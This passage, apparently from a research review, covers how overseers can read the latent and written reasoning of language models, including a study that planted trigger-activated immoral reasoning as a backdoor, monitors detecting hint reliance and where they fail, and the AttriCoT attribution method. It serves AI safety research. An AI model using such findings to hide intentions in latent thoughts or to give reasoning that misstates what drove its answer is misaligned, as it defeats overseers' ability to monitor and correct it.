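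Researchers have had some success reading the intermediate reasoning of fully latent models. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) applied the logit lens to Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama. In one arithmetic problem, someone spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. Coconut's top-ranked token was "30" at one latent thought, "40" at a later one and "70" at the last, which matches the steps a person would write.

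To test this systematically, they took the ten highest-ranked tokens at each thought and searched backwards from the answer. A known solution counted as found if the numbers for all its steps appeared in a possible order. For problems that the models answered correctly, the search found a solution 65% to 93% of the time. The best of five solutions borrowed from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists of tokens weren't so long that any solution would match.

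The higher figures depend on a generous rule that lets the search take numbers from the question as well as from the thoughts. Without it, the figure for Coconut on GPT-2 falls from 93% to 65%, and the figures for the other three models fall from 65–71% to 8–17%. Those three mostly store intermediate results, not the numbers used to compute them. The omission matters less because anyone can see the numbers in the question, but the decoded "trace" is often a list of results, and the reader has to work out how the model got them. The thoughts rarely show whether the model added or multiplied.

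An overseer usually doesn't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried a second method, which guesses what calculation each thought contains and tests the guess by changing a number in the question. For example, if a thought seems to hold $10 \times 3 = 30$, changing the 3 to a 4 should change its top number to 40. They ran three such tests on each step. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could verify a full chain for 93% of correct answers when only one test per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three did.

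The share of verified chains was much lower for wrong answers than for correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points for the same model, so a missing chain might serve as a warning that the answer is wrong. The method does less well for Coconut on Llama, where the share of verified chains was up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2.

The tests are the best evidence that latent thoughts are legible, but they cover only 460 problems in which every number is different and fits in a single token. More importantly, Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts resemble such solutions. A model that learned to reason in vectors without written examples, as the training argument proposes, might be much harder to decode.

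### Detecting bad intentions in latent thoughts

Researchers can look for the right answers in arithmetic, but an overseer is more interested in things like deception. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) planted harmful reasoning in a Coconut-style GPT-2 and tried to detect it. The model learned from 10,000 social situations, each with written examples of moral and immoral reasoning. When the prompt contained one trigger, T, the model learned from the immoral reasoning but still gave a moral answer. A second trigger, O, made it give immoral answers, but only when T was also present.

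The training worked as intended. The model gave moral answers 94.2% of the time with no trigger, 91.7% with T alone and 93.8% with O alone, but only 12.4% with both. Ramjee then trained linear probes on the latent thoughts to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with O alone, and tested them, without further training, on distinguishing prompts with T alone from prompts with no trigger, where the answers look nearly the same. The probes were right 89.4% of the time at the first thought but only 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing.

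Ramjee concludes that the model plans harm early and then suppresses it, so monitors should look at early thoughts. A simpler explanation is that the probe could succeed by detecting a trace of the trigger, T, since only one set of prompts in each comparison contains it. Such a trace might also fade over six thoughts. Testing a harmless trigger that appeared equally often in training would help separate the two explanations. The experiment does show that a model's thoughts can carry hidden information that changes what it will do, and that its ordinary answers give almost no sign of this information.

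### Comparing monitors on both kinds of reasoning

The most direct comparison is in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026), which monitored models with written reasoning, latent reasoning or no reasoning, all based on the same one-billion-parameter Llama. Some prompts included a hint with the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is 1020". A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitors saw only the run with the hint.

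On arithmetic, written reasoning helped reveal when a model had relied on a hint. The model's answer contradicted the last step of its working 79% of the time when it relied on the hint, compared with 4% otherwise. On everyday questions, the equivalent mismatch occurred 26% of the time, against 7%. The reasoning was less revealing there because almost any answer to an everyday question can be given a plausible reason. Replacing the reasoning with text from another problem in the cases where the model relied on a hint raised the monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82 (0.5 is chance).

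On arithmetic, a monitor that read the logit lens's output for the latent models did as well as one that read written reasoning. The output didn't help on everyday questions, where the decoded thoughts were mostly unreadable. One of the latent models, SIM-CoT, had been trained so that a decoder could turn each thought into a written step, but on everyday questions that decoder produced little more than a fixed pattern beginning with "People".

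A probe on the model's internal states at the answer was the best monitor in most settings, and it worked for every kind of reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent.

The results on unfamiliar data are less reassuring for latent reasoning. On a new set of arithmetic problems, the probe scored between 0.85 and 0.91 for all the models. On a new set of everyday questions, it scored 0.76 for written reasoning, 0.74 for CODI and 0.53 for SIM-CoT, which is barely better than guessing. The model with no reasoning scored 0.88, so the probe didn't need written reasoning to work.

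The comparison also gives the probe an advantage that an overseer may not have. Researchers trained it on examples labelled by whether the model had relied on the hint. They could label these examples because they knew what to look for and could rerun each problem without the hint. A general-purpose language model with no such training scored 0.87 on the new problems by reading the written arithmetic. A monitor that reads text can notice a behaviour that nobody has collected examples of, which may be the main advantage of text over a vector. The models had also been trained to rely on hints, which makes the behaviour more regular than it might be if it had arisen naturally.

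### Finding the sentences that matter

Readable reasoning also allows causal tests without any derivatives. An overseer can delete a sentence and see what changes. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turned this into a method called AttriCoT. It divides the question and the model's reasoning into units, such as sentences or steps, removes them one at a time, and measures how much less likely each later unit becomes. In the simplest version, the influence of unit $i$ on a later unit $y_j$ is

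$$\frac{1}{n_j}\Big[\log P(y_j \mid \text{all earlier units}) - \log P(y_j \mid \text{all earlier units except } i)\Big]$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in $y_j$. Each forward pass gives the effect of one removal on everything that follows, so the number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of units. For a question with 5 units and an output with 60, it takes 66 passes to score 2,070 pairs. The method needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights or gradients.

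Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of problems. They removed the units that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of later text fell. AttriCoT beat an earlier removal method in nearly every case and did much better than asking a language model which steps mattered. On logic puzzles its lead over the earlier method was small, and for one model it came second. A method that takes less compute, changing attention weights inside a single layer and skipping most of the network, scored less than half as well on arithmetic.

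The question's influence score is high at first, falls as the reasoning develops and rises again in the middle or later stages. Wei and colleagues think the models may be going back to the question to check an answer, although they haven't tested this.

The evaluation somewhat favours AttriCoT because it tests methods by removing text, which is also how AttriCoT ranks units. Removing one unit at a time can also miss redundancy, as when a model states the same result twice. A variant that also removes some pairs of units scored only slightly better overall.

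AttriCoT holds the later text fixed, as a backward pass through written reasoning does. It measures whether the model would still have assigned a high probability to its original next sentence, not what the model would have written instead. To find out what it would have written, a researcher has to delete the sentence being tested and have the model generate the rest again many times. This takes much more compute, but it includes the influence that passes through the choice of words.
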